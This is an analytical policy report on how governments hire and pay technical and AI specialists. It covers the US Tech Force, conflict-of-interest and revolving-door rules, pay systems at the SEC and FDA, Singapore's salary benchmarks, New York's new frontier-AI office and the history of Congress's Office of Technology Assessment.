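| June | Vetted and available to agencies | 911 |
| June | In post | About 60 |
| November | In post | About 500 |

By June, the main constraint appeared to be demand from agencies, although Kupor had said in January that he was not worried about demand and that the "big challenge is supply". OPM had 911 candidates who had passed a technical assessment, a CV review and at least one interview: 431 software engineers, 271 project managers and 209 data analysts. If agencies had hired nearly all of them, the programme would have come close to its target that summer. Instead, Kupor had to send a memorandum urging agencies to look at the list of candidates before advertising similar jobs of their own. He also asked them to remove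 obstacles such as shortages of interviewers, unconfirmed funding and slow security checks.

Fellows enter through Schedule A, which is supposed to be faster than ordinary hiring. But applications for the first round closed on 2 February, and 100 days later, in mid-May, only about ten people had started work. The exemption shortens the competition but does little to speed up the steps after it. Security clearance alone usually takes two to six months, or longer in complicated cases. LawAI recommends interim clearances, which let people begin work while the full check continues, and says agencies use them unevenly.

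Federal technology managers have complained about the same stages of the process. Dawn Zimmer, chief information officer at the Energy Department, said in June that bringing selected candidates on board still took a long time. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's programme for approving cloud services, wrote in August that the preference for veterans had made Tech Force hiring difficult. His employer then temporarily placed him on administrative leave, which may discourage other managers from reporting problems.

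The older Presidential Management Fellows programme, for recent graduates in many fields, had a similar weakness. OPM chose the finalists but left agencies to decide whether to hire them. Over the ten years before it ended in 2025, about half the finalists never got a federal job. Agencies had to pay OPM $8,000 for each finalist they hired, and some candidates probably gave up during the long wait. LawAI suggests that OPM match Tech Force candidates with agencies, perhaps using a system like the one that assigns new American doctors to hospitals. That would also stop well-known agencies from taking all the best candidates.

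The programme has speeded up since June, adding about 440 people in five months. At that rate it would reach 1,000 in spring 2027, a year after the original deadline. Its pace is about four times that of the surge, although this somewhat overstates the difference, because the surge was for AI specialists and the Tech Force also takes project managers and general software engineers. Kupor plans more recruitment drives for particular departments, modelled on NASA Force, which began in March.

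### People with two employers

The managers lent by technology companies raise a harder problem than slow hiring. They take unpaid leave for one or two years, remain employees of their companies and do not have to sell their shares. Many also hold restricted stock units, which are shares their company has promised to hand over in instalments ("vest") while they stay employed.

Federal criminal law limits such arrangements. Section 208 bars officials from taking part in matters in which they have a financial interest, such as shares. Section 209 bars them from accepting pay for their government work from anyone other than the government. Kupor argues in *Pounding the Rock at OPM* (2026) that section 209 was an "existential challenge" to the programme, because almost anyone worth recruiting from industry would have substantial deferred pay and few would come if they had to give it up.

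In March 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised in *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209 to Continued Receipt* (2026) that the shares could generally keep vesting. The office asked whether there would be "an intentional, direct link" between the shares and the government work. It considered how much business the company does with the agency and whether the employee could influence the agency on the company's behalf. It also considered the company's stated and apparent reasons for the payment, whether people outside government would receive it too, and whether the company distributes it on a basis unrelated to government service.

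OPM described a hypothetical employee who is awarded shares in December 2024, vesting in equal quarterly instalments over three years, and who starts a year in government in January 2026. A third of the award would vest during that year. If the award were worth $600,000, the company would hand over $200,000 in shares, about as much as the highest Tech Force salary.

The opinion treats these shares as pay for earlier work. The timing supports this, because the company made the award before anyone discussed a government job. But the employee receives the shares only by staying employed by the company, and gains if the share price rises in the meantime. Under the opinion, the arrangement is not unlawful on its face, but individual cases still depend on their facts. The opinion does not cover top executives or start-ups.

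OPM asked the office to assume that recruits would stay out of every matter affecting their own company. Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, told Nextgov/FCW, "That's where the danger is", and said that advising on AI while holding AI stock would have been unacceptable in that White House. Cynthia Brown of Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, a watchdog group, asked why the government was replacing its own workforce with people who might still be beholden to an outside employer. Michael Fallings, an employment lawyer, wondered which employer such recruits would be more loyal to.

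Kupor told Rogelberg that government should weigh the risk against the benefit of hiring people with different experience, and that OPM would not let recruits from industry make purchasing decisions. OPM also told the Justice Department that the recruits would work on separate technology projects at grade 14 and have no role in making policy.

These limits would keep a manager on leave from Microsoft out of a decision on a Microsoft contract. They would work less well if the same manager led a team choosing which AI model to build a new service on. Any choice would affect Microsoft, as the winner or as a competitor, and once the service worked, the agency would have a strong reason to buy whatever it ran on. A manager who withdrew from every such choice could not do much of the job. The programme would be safer if it put these managers on work where the supplier had already been chosen, or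 recruited them from companies that sell little to the government.

The rules on later employment are looser. Section 207 permanently bars former officials from representing a company to the government over a particular matter, such as a contract, in which they took a substantial part, but it does not stop them from joining the company. The further restrictions that begin at basic pay of $197,220 would apply to almost no Tech Force member. CREW's *Request for investigation of OPM Director Scott Kupor's financial conflicts of interest* (2026), a complaint to OPM's inspector general, said it was unclear what safeguards the programme had against the revolving door.

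The complaint is mainly about Kupor's own shares. In December 2025 he publicly named Robinhood, a share-trading company, as a Tech Force partner while he held stock in it. In June 2026 he sold $1.7 million to $3.5 million of that stock. NOTUS's *OPM Director Scott Kupor Publicly Touted Robinhood. He’s Also an Investor* reports that, according to his spokesperson, the Office of Government Ethics had not suggested selling the shares because OPM has no financial relationship with the company. That reply covers what the ethics office asked of him before he took the job, but the Tech Force partnership came later, so CREW asked whether anyone had reviewed his holdings again after the launch.

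Such disputes are older than the Tech Force. Under Biden, a political appointee gave ethics waivers to Mina Hsiang, head of the US Digital Service, who had held a stake in an AI defence contractor. POGO, another watchdog, asked the White House budget office to withdraw them. Officials much more senior than Tech Force staff also return to industry. In July 2026 the government's chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, was about to return to Palantir, one of the partner companies, according to *Greg Barbaccia to return to Palantir after leaving government* (Robles, DiMolfetta and Kelley, 2026). Researchers have studied the effects of such moves at financial regulators for years, but the Tech Force is too new for similar research.

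### Where chief AI officers go next

Each federal agency has a chief AI officer who oversees its AI. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* examined the careers of 27 who had left the role and found that the job mostly reinforced the careers they already had and seldom sent them in a new direction.

That somewhat eases the fear that officials use AI posts as a route into the AI industry, but it may have more to do with who got the job. According to FedScoop, many of the Biden administration's chief AI officers held another post at the same time, generally in technology or data. A chief data officer who takes on AI for two years and then becomes a data executive elsewhere has stayed in the same field, and might have had the same career without the AI title. Separating the two explanations would require comparing the officers with similar officials who never held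 the AI role.

The study also covers only 27 people, so each is nearly 4% of the total and a few unusual careers could change the result noticeably. If 20 of the 27 had stayed in their existing line of work, for example, and the group were a random sample of such officials, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between about 55% and 87%. The study can show that a dramatic change of career is not the normal outcome for these officials, but it cannot give a reliable rate for moves to a particular kind of employer. It is also a poor guide to what a 27-year-old Tech Force engineer will do, because senior officials have much longer careers to build on.

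### Whether two years is long enough

Kupor has said he expects many Tech Force members to leave for private companies, and he presents this as an attraction, which it probably is. Short terms appeal to people who would never commit to 20 years in government, and they keep the government's knowledge current. Former members may also help from outside, for instance by building products that suit an agency's needs.

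The government has to keep replacing Tech Force recruits. If the Tech Force recruited 1,000 people a year for two years each and none stayed, it would have 2,000 in post from the second year onwards and lose half of them every year. At 500 recruits a year, the total would level off at 1,000. If a third of a yearly intake of 1,000 took permanent jobs and never left, replacing the 20,000 technologists who left in 2025 would still take 60 years.

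Two years is enough time to build a tool that other staff can then run, but it is short for replacing a tax or payments system, where an engineer may spend months learning how the old software behaves and why. When that engineer leaves, the agency is left without anyone who can explain the code unless a permanent employee has worked alongside the team. The teams report directly to agency heads, which LawAI warns could isolate them from permanent employees.

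LawAI proposes giving fellows who finish their terms "non-competitive eligibility", which would let agencies hire them into permanent posts without making them compete with the general public. Former Peace Corps volunteers already have this right. LawAI favours making it last three years, so that fellows could work in industry and then return to government. It also suggests sending some existing civil servants to the partner companies for a year or two. Kupor likewise wants federal workers to be able to spend a few years in the private sector.

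James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, called the Tech Force a "band-aid" after the dismissals of 2025, in *Walkinshaw Statement on Trump Administration’s Band-Aid Solution to Rebuild Federal Tech Talent*. Then, in November 2026, he introduced a bill to give technology fellows a faster route to permanent jobs, according to Newhouse (2026) in *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*.

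The Digital Corps might provide an early test of the lasting effect of short-term appointments. In July 2026 it graduated its largest class yet, as Robles (2026) reported in *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*, and Kupor told the fellows that the government had "starved for talent". The number of those fellows still in federal jobs a year later would be a better guide to that effect than the number of people the Tech Force recruits. Even permanent jobs offer limited protection against losing staff, though. The IRS lost a quarter of its technology staff in a single year, and faster hiring would not have kept them there.

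## Public bodies that pay closer to the market: US financial regulators and Singapore

Some public bodies left the ordinary pay scale long before governments began recruiting AI specialists. US banking regulators have set their own salaries since 1989, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock market, has done so since 2002. The SEC can now pay an experienced specialist almost 50% more than the general federal limit. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, gained a similar power over its scientists' pay in 2016, and Singapore ties public salaries to private earnings. Their records and two field experiments suggest that better pay attracts more applicants and more capable ones. It does less to speed up hiring, and no regulator can offer pay close to the value of the shares that a successful AI laboratory gives its staff.

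### How the regulators left the general scale

In 1989, while hundreds of American savings and loan associations (mortgage lenders) were failing, Congress passed a law that let the federal banking regulators set their own pay but required them to keep pay and benefits comparable with one another's. According to *Financial Regulators* (2007), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, Congress wanted to help the regulators recruit and keep staff without bidding against each other. Each agency kept its own pay schedule, and GAO (1991) examined how four of them coordinated.

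The SEC stayed on the general pay scale and lost staff as a result. About a third left between 1998 and 2000. The staff union, NTEU, told the Senate Banking Committee that turnover was below 5% a year at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and had its own pay system. Staff from the two agencies sometimes did similar work side by side, and the SEC's staff knew they earned less.

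A law signed in January 2002 let the SEC match the pay of bank examiners. It passed the House by 404 votes to 22 and the Senate without opposition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Securities Fees and SEC Pay Parity*. The vote is weak evidence of support for higher public pay, because the same law cut the fees that investors and companies paid on securities. In its plan for the new pay system, the SEC promised Congress something "modest", with a wider gap between the pay of supervisors and their staff, different treatment for some specialised occupations, and rises based partly on merit.

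An agency that is allowed to pay more also needs the money to do so. The FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, are funded by levies on banks and do not need a yearly budget from Congress. Levies also fund the US board that inspects company auditors. The SEC collects fees too, but Congress decides each year how much it may spend. The SEC received $24.8 million to start its new pay structure in 2002, and held back about $5.86 million to keep paying the higher salaries until mid-November if the next budget was late. Without that reserve, it might have had to cut pay or send staff home, according to the FLRA's *Securities and Exchange Commission Washington, D.C. and National Treasury Employees Union*, an account of the pay dispute that followed.

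### What the SEC pays now

The SEC caps pay at $289,400 a year for ordinary staff, including extra pay for expensive cities, and at $318,642 for senior officers, according to its *Compensation Overview*. These figures date from 2025 but still applied in early 2026. *Senior Officer- Director* (2026), a job advertisement, listed the same $318,642 maximum. *Financial Management Specialist Job in Washington, DC* (2026) advertised a grade 14 post paying up to $256,833, the maximum implied by the 2025 chart.

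| Staff | Highest salary |
|---|---|
| General federal scale, Washington | $197,200 |
| General limit for executives and senior scientists | $228,000 |
| SEC, grade 14, Washington | $256,833 |
| SEC, all ordinary staff | $289,400 |
| SEC, senior officers | $318,642 |

OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026) gives the two general limits. The SEC's cap for ordinary staff is 47% above the lower limit. It is also above the $252,000 maximum in Google DeepMind's advertised range for researchers who evaluate new models, but about 83% of the $350,000 minimum in Anthropic's range for safety researchers in San Francisco. A testing centre with the SEC's freedom to set pay could compete for a good number of people on salary alone.

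The SEC also lets specialists earn top salaries without managing anyone. It reserves grades 15 and 17 for supervisors but not grade 16, where a specialist in Washington can reach the pay cap. However, the SEC bases starting salaries on years of relevant experience, and most recruits start well below the maximum. This rule would work poorly for hiring AI researchers, because a 28-year-old who has spent three years on frontier models may know more about them than someone with twenty years in software. An AI agency that adopted the SEC's pay ranges would do better to set starting salaries differently.

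### The drug regulator's special authority

The 21st Century Cures Act, passed in December 2016, let the FDA appoint scientific, technical and professional staff directly and pay them up to $400,000. Only staff in the highest executive band can earn that much, and the head of the agency must approve each of their salaries. GAO's *FDA Workforce* (2022) reports that the top band for everyone else had a maximum of $235,553 in Washington in 2021, 37% above the ordinary limit.

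The FDA was slow to use the authority. It had 379 people on the new system at the end of September 2020, almost four years after the act, and 1,150 a year later, about 6% of its workforce. Most were existing employees moved from other pay systems, so the money went more to retention than to recruitment. Hiring managers had to justify in writing why each candidate was "outstanding". The centre that regulates vaccines and other biological products limited its use of the system because it doubted it could afford the salaries in later years.

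A related provision was less successful. It raised top pay to $400,000 in a special service for senior biomedical scientists and expanded the service from 500 to 2,000 places. As of May 2020, the health department had still not used these new powers, according to *GAO finds HHS not using new authority for hiring top scientists* (Mezher, 2020).

By 2024 the FDA's own special hiring authority had become its usual means of recruiting. Eastern Research Group's *PDUFA VII/BsUFA III Hiring and Retention Assessment* (2025), by a consulting firm that the FDA hired, covers staff who review medicines in posts supported by drug companies' fees. In fiscal 2024, the drug centre used the authority to hire about 80% of its recruits to these posts. Congress has also extended the authority to food, cosmetics and some operational jobs, as the FDA's *Title 21* explains.

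The special authority probably speeds up hiring. The personnel office took an average of 36 working days to process an ordinary specialist under it, compared with about 69 for a competitive promotion post. The full average for the competitive post was 162 days, but 93 of those went on finding and interviewing candidates, which the hiring centre does separately under the special authority and which the 36 days leave out. Staff told the consultants that the whole process usually took between 5 and 18 months, which is longer than an AI researcher who can change laboratories in a week would wait.

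Retention looks better. From October 2023 to the end of 2024, 4.6% of the drug centre's staff left, compared with a yearly average of 6% from 2018 to 2020. It is hard to know how much of this is due to pay. In 2019 the FDA's salaries were still below the market, by 10% for one group of supervising lawyers and by more at higher levels. FDA officials also told GAO that the pandemic and home working had probably encouraged people to stay.

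Then, in 2025, the government cut the FDA's staff. The agency's drug centre shrank from 6,058 people to 5,044 within a year, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. Departures still exceeded hiring in the second quarter of fiscal 2026 (Pink Sheet, *US FDA’s CDER, CBER Continue Hiring Staff, But More Continue To Leave*). By June 2026 the FDA had permission to recruit 2,200 people, after cutting more than 3,000 the year before (Farhat 2026, *USFDA to Hire 2,200 Staff After Major Layoffs*).

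### Singapore's benchmark

Singapore goes further than any American agency by applying market-linked pay to the whole government. A 1994 white paper, *Competitive Salaries for Competent and Honest Government*, tied the pay of ministers and top civil servants to earnings in six private professions. This was meant to let able people serve without a large sacrifice and to give officials less reason to take bribes.

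The government changed the formula in 2012, after public anger about the results. The new benchmark for a junior cabinet minister was the median income of the 1,000 highest-earning citizens, minus 40% to reflect the ideal of public service. That came to S$1.1 million a year, or 20 months' pay at S$55,000 a month. Thirteen months' pay was fixed, and the other seven depended on the minister's performance and on the economy, including the incomes of the poorest fifth of workers.

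Singapore's policy for ordinary officials is to keep their pay in line with the market but not above it. In August 2022, for example, the government raised the pay of about 23,000 civil servants by 5% to 14% because private salaries had moved ahead.

AI engineers in Singapore's government mostly work for the Government Technology Agency (GovTech), which builds digital services for other departments. GovTech is a statutory board, a public body with its own legal identity, so it can run a pay scheme separate from the civil service's. It compares its engineers' pay with pay at technology companies rather than with that of administrators of the same rank. It is hard to tell how closely its pay for AI engineers matches the companies', because Singapore explains engineers' pay in far less detail than ministers' pay.

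Singapore's 40% discount gives a rough idea of what a similar rule would mean elsewhere. Anthropic's London salary range for safety researchers starts at £250,000. Taking 40% off leaves £150,000, close to the £145,000 that Britain's AI Security Institute can pay. The same calculation for San Francisco gives $210,000, a little above the general federal pay limit and well within the SEC's. So on salary alone, Britain already pays its testers about what Singapore's rule for ministers would give. If the benchmark included shares, the result would be several times higher, which is more than any government pays.

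Singapore is weak evidence that high pay produces good government, though it is often the first example people give. The country also recruits school-leavers through competitive scholarships that oblige them to work for the state for several years, and it prosecutes corruption vigorously. Nobody can tell from its history whether the same institutions would have worked as well with lower salaries.

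### What higher pay buys

Experiments can separate these things, although nobody has run one on AI researchers. In 2011 Mexico's government recruited about 350 people to work on community development in 167 poor municipalities. The programme randomly varied the salary it announced at 106 recruitment sites (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013, *Strengthening State Capabilities*). Some sites offered 5,000 pesos a month, a third more than the 3,750 offered at the others. Applicants took tests of reasoning, personality and motivation for public service. The programme then randomised job offers, so the researchers could see whether pay affected acceptance as well as applications.

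The sites offering the higher salary attracted applicants who had earned more in previous jobs, scored better on the reasoning test, and were at least as interested in public service. Higher pay increased the share of candidates who accepted an offer by about 15 percentage points, from around 43%. The estimated elasticity of labour supply was roughly 2, which means an employer paying 10% more could maintain a workforce about 20% larger.

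The study did not measure how well the recruits did their jobs. It also tested a moderate pay rise, in a labour market where most applicants had modest alternatives. The SEC's 47% advantage over the general scale is similar in size to that rise, so the experiment gives some support to an exemption like the SEC's. It is not useful evidence about whether $289,400 would attract someone to whom a laboratory is offering the same salary plus a million dollars in shares.

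In *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, Ashraf, Bandiera, Davenport and colleagues (2020) studied career prospects instead of salary. Zambia's government was recruiting for a new post, community health assistant, in 48 districts. In a randomly chosen half, posters stressed the chance of promotion within the health service, while in the rest they stressed helping the community. All the recruits had the same pay and prospects once hired, so any later difference in their work had to come from who had applied and who had been selected.

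The career posters did attract some people who cared less about others, but these were mainly weaker candidates, and the selection panels turned them down. Those hired in the career districts were more able and just as public-spirited. They made 29% more home visits, and the share of underweight young children in their areas fell by about a quarter relative to the other districts. Better incentives worked here because the panels also screened applicants carefully. For an AI institute, that would mean keeping its technical tests and interviews even when it hires in a hurry.

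Evidence from Uganda is less encouraging. Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, varied what potential health promoters expected to earn in a new job. Higher expected earnings attracted more applicants but discouraged some of the most socially motivated, apparently because people took the money as a sign that the job did less for the community. Socially motivated recruits stayed longer and performed better.

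That seems less likely to happen with AI testers. Few candidates would mistake a government safety job paying $290,000 for a commercial one, because laboratories pay more for similar work. The Zambian result may be harder to transfer, because the career promised there was inside government, whereas a young AI specialist's best prospects are usually outside it. A public body that advertises its experience as good for a career is therefore partly advertising the revolving door between government and industry.

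### Does the prospect of an industry job soften enforcement?

Officials who hope for an industry job may work harder and bring more ambitious cases, because employers want people who have shown that they know the subject and can win. The usual worry is the opposite, that they will go easy on possible employers.

The most direct test at the SEC is deHaan, Kedia, Koh and colleagues (2015), *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*. They followed the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. They judged how tough enforcement was by the share of investors' losses that the SEC recovered, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant. Overall, lawyers who later left for private law firms had enforced more aggressively than those who stayed. There were signs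 of the opposite in some smaller groups, notably lawyers based in Washington.

The study covers only cases that the SEC brought. A lawyer could more safely please a future employer by never opening a case, and the data would not show it. Law firms are also unusual employers because they sell the ability to fight the SEC, so a lawyer's fierce reputation is worth money to them. An AI company hiring a former evaluator may care more about what that person knows about its rivals or the government's tests.

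Patent examiners are perhaps a closer match, because they are technical staff who make many separate decisions about companies that might employ them. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that US examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and were also lenient towards other likely employers. The effect was strongest when the firms were recruiting, and the extra patents were lower in quality.

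AI evaluation has features of both settings. Publishing a serious flaw in a leading model advertises a tester's skill, and laboratories hire people who find such flaws. But much of the work involves judgements that nobody outside sees, such as whether to spend another week on a worrying result, and only a handful of companies do the hiring. The SEC study is more reassuring about published findings than about these private decisions. Having two people sign off on each decision, and barring testers from work on a company once they start discussing a job with it, would guard against the worst cases.

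Higher pay could make staff less eager to leave, but it can also bring them under stricter rules when they do. Restrictions on contacting a former agency begin at a salary of $197,220, and every SEC senior officer earns at least $205,772. In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao found that federal salaries bunch just below the threshold, particularly in agencies that regulate high-paying industries. They conclude that some regulators give up part of their pay to keep their outside options open. An agency that pays AI specialists more would therefore have to accept that a few candidates will refuse the rise or the job.

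### Fairness to colleagues

In 2001 the union complained of unfairness between agencies, and Congress responded by extending the privilege. Similarly, consultants warned in 2020 that the FDA's centres were using the special authority unevenly and that staff might see this as unfair, and two years later Congress opened the authority to more of them. Each exemption seems to give similar workers who are left out a reasonable claim to one of their own.

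Equal pay across a government is also unfair, since a machine-learning engineer gives up much more pay than an administrator does. But that won't console a statistician who has spent ten years at the same agency and now trains a newcomer on twice the salary. The FDA handles this better by moving existing staff on to the new system, which costs more but is affordable for a small body. If the US testing centre has about 30 staff, raising all of them from the general federal maximum to the SEC's would cost another $2.8 million a year before overheads. That is more than a quarter of its last regular appropriation from Congress but very little for a government. Doing the same for everyone in federal technology would cost far more.

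### Who should pay the regulator

A levy spares taxpayers the cost of higher salaries and protects a regulator from a hostile legislature, but it also makes the regulator depend on the companies it supervises. The usual example of this risk is the Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw American savings institutions. Its largest payer, Washington Mutual, supplied 12% to 15% of its revenue and could have switched regulators by changing its type of licence. The office remained lenient with the bank despite serious problems with its lending. Washington Mutual collapsed in 2008, and Congress abolished the office soon afterwards.

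Much of the trouble with Washington Mutual came from the bank's freedom to leave its regulator. Companies have far less bargaining power when a levy is compulsory and its rates are fixed by law. Dependence on a few large payers is harder to avoid in AI. If five frontier developers funded a regulator equally, each would supply 20% of its income, a larger share than Washington Mutual ever supplied.

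Money from industry can bring other obligations. Drug companies have paid the FDA fees since 1992 so that it can hire enough reviewers to work quickly, and every five years the agency negotiates performance goals with them. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that medicines approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, although the FDA disputed their data. An AI regulator could take industry money without accepting deadlines for clearing models, but AI developers would ask for them.

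### New York's frontier AI office

New York will soon try these ideas on frontier AI. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The office is called DIGIT, short for Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. Large developers must register with it, publish a safety framework, send it quarterly assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The public will also be able to report incidents, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

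The department is already funded entirely by charges to the institutions it regulates and receives nothing from the state's general fund. The act appears to extend this arrangement to AI by having large developers share DIGIT's costs. The levy is safer here than it would be for a separate agency, because the department supervises more than 3,000 banks, insurers and other firms. Even if a few AI companies paid for all of DIGIT, they would supply only a small part of the department's income.

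But New York has copied the way the regulators are funded, not the way they pay. The department's staff are state civil servants on the state's salary grades, which a levy does not by itself raise. Without an exemption like the SEC's, DIGIT may have the money to hire good engineers but not be allowed to offer salaries they will accept.

The first full-time employee of DIGIT, New York State's new AI oversight office, is a lawyer. Governor Kathy Hochul named Marc Gilman deputy director on 21 September 2026, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). Gilman had been head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company in California, and teaches compliance at Fordham University. That background suits the first few months, when the office has to set up registration and write rules. But DIGIT must also produce a yearly report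 on the safety of frontier models, and finding what is missing from a laboratory's assessment of catastrophic risk is a different job.

The office opened registration in November. On 17 November the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a separate unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The two bodies will probably want some of the same specialists, so sharing a technical team would make sense.

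A financial regulator has some advantages as a home for AI expertise because it is used to handling companies' secrets and examining unwilling firms. Keshav Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, points out that states could share confidential AI safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. If other states joined, one good team of engineers in New York could be useful to all of them.

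The record of state regulators in banking is less encouraging. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and colleagues, 2014) studied American banks that state and federal supervisors examined in turn, and found that the federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often. It attributed the states' leniency to concern for the local economy and, to some extent, to thinner resources, and found no sign that the revolving door explained it. Resources are the greater worry for New York, which has less local business to protect than California would, since most frontier developers have their headquarters in California.

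Recruits will also have to consider whether the law will last. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and a White House official told Spangler that the "most restrictive States should not dictate national AI policy". A successful challenge could leave DIGIT with little to enforce, and engineers may be reluctant to take that risk for a state salary.

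## Advice to a legislature: the US Office of Technology Assessment and its successors

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was a small agency that advised the US Congress on science and technology. Congress created it in 1972 and stopped funding it in 1995. Since then legislators have relied on other advisers, including a team at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) and scientists whom outside organisations pay to work in congressional offices. In October 2026 five members of the House introduced a bill to bring the office back.

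### Why Congress wanted its own experts

By the 1960s Congress was voting on huge scientific programmes, and most of the people who could explain them worked for the president. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees often took advice from the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend the money. In 1972, during the debate on creating OTA, Representative Chuck Mosher said Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the agencies' experts. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* quotes both men.

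The executive can also stop its own advisers from publishing their findings. In June 2026 the administration did this to the Commerce Department's testing centre, and Congress lost access to the centre's assessments of AI models. Companies know more about their models than any official does, but they have a product to sell. The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) argues that legislators should not have to rely solely on "the sparknotes from a salesman".

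### How the office worked

A board of twelve members of Congress, three from each party in each house, governed OTA. The board appointed a director, who served for up to six years and sat on the board without a vote.

Early quarrels broke out despite this balance. By 1977 the first director had resigned, the board's Republican vice-chair had quit, and a *New York Times* columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking over the office. Some board members had their own aides working in the office. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) says the office recovered because the board stopped involving itself in hiring and in choosing advisory panels, and because John Gibbons, director from 1979, kept out of partisan fights.

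OTA's budget rose from $2 million in fiscal 1974 to $21.3 million in fiscal 1995, or about $33 million in 2019 prices. Congress capped OTA's staff at 143 from fiscal 1985, and the agency hired contractors for subjects its staff did not cover.

The chair of any congressional committee could request a study, including on behalf of the committee's senior minority member. The board could also commission one, and the director could start one after consulting the board. An ordinary member of Congress could not request one. OTA's staff then put together a panel of experts and interested parties who disagreed with one another. The staff gathered evidence with the contractors' help and sent the work out for peer review. Federal agencies had to supply any information OTA asked for. The finished report went to the committee and usually to the public. It set out options and left the choice to Congress.

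### One study, from request to law

On 3 February 1983 Jack Brooks, the Democratic chairman of the House Committee on Government Operations, asked OTA to review the scientific evidence on polygraphs, or lie detectors. The committee's senior Republican, Frank Horton, supported the request. Brooks asked only whether the tests were accurate, so OTA did not have to judge whether they were ethical or constitutional.

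The question became urgent in March, when President Reagan ordered agencies to let investigators use polygraphs on staff suspected of leaking secrets, with penalties for those who refused. In June the Defense Department proposed to screen people with access to certain secrets, whether or not anyone suspected them. Brooks won an amendment that stopped the department from starting before 15 April 1984, to give Congress time to study the plan. OTA presented its findings at a hearing on 19 October, eight and a half months after the request, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Administration's Initiatives to Expand Polygraph Use and Impose Lifelong Censorship* (1983).

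*Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983), by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), was a technical memorandum, which was narrower than a full assessment. OTA found ten studies of real criminal investigations that met its minimum standards. On average, examiners in these studies correctly identified 86.3% of guilty people and wrongly identified 19.1% of innocent people as liars, but the false-positive rate ranged from 0 to 75%. OTA found almost no research on using polygraphs to screen employees.

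The final chapter, the Office of Technology Assessment's *Conclusions*, explains why screening would produce many false accusations even if the test were much better. Suppose that a share *p* of the people tested are guilty, and that the test is right with probability *a* for guilty and innocent people alike. The share of those it flags who are really guilty is then:

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*))

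If the test is 95% accurate and 50 people in 1,000 are guilty, it flags about 47 guilty people and 47 innocent ones, so about half of its accusations are correct. If only one person in 1,000 is guilty, it flags about 50 innocent people, and about 2% of its accusations are correct. Even a 99% accurate test would then make about ten false accusations for each correct one.

The intelligence agencies disagreed. The CIA said it had classified research supporting its tests, but OTA did not review that research. The National Security Agency said its tests produced very few false positives in practice. OTA had therefore shown that the public evidence did not support screening, but it had not ruled out that screening could work.

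The committee used the findings in a November report opposing the new policies, and six Republicans dissented from the report. Reagan withdrew his order in February 1984 after an uproar in Congress. The Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Held Unaware of Lie Test Scope* reports that he signed a broader one in November 1985 and scaled it back the next month, after Secretary of State George Shultz threatened to resign if asked to take the test.

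It is hard to say how much of this was OTA's doing. Brooks's committee had already rejected polygraphs in 1965 and 1976, so the study gave better arguments to people who had mostly made up their minds. It may have had more influence on a later debate about private employers. Edward Kennedy quotes its conclusion on screening in *Polygraphs in the Workplace* (1987), the record of a hearing by the Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources. New York's attorney general, Robert Abrams, applied the 19% error rate to nearly 2 million tests a year and told the senators that at least 400,000 honest people had been branded as liars. He misused the figure, which came from criminal investigations, and OTA had warned against applying it elsewhere. His calculation also assumed that everyone tested was honest.

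The next year Congress passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act, which restricts testing by private employers, according to EPIC's *Polygraph Testing*. An earlier version that the House passed did not cover government workers, whom Brooks had asked about, the Los Angeles Times reported in *House Acts to Restrict Use of Lie Tests by Employers*.

### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won both houses in November 1994 after promising to shrink government, and OTA was an easy early cut. The Senate Republican Policy Committee argued that the Congressional Research Service, which answers members' questions, could probably take over much of OTA's work. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* notes that critics had raised similar objections before OTA existed. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee on Congress's budget, admitted that OTA had "done a good job" but said other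 agencies did the same thing.

Critics had also complained for years that OTA was slow. Its reports could take 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, a former Republican chairman of the House science committee, wrote in 2001 that they too often came well after the decision.

The charge of partisanship centred on a 1984 paper that doubted Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper. Gibbons had three outside analysts review it and, when they praised it, refused to withdraw it. A paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, replied that the three were unsympathetic to missile defence. But the same Heritage paper found OTA's quality controls as careful as those of Congress's other agencies. In 1988 an Associated Press headline called OTA a "nonpartisan player".

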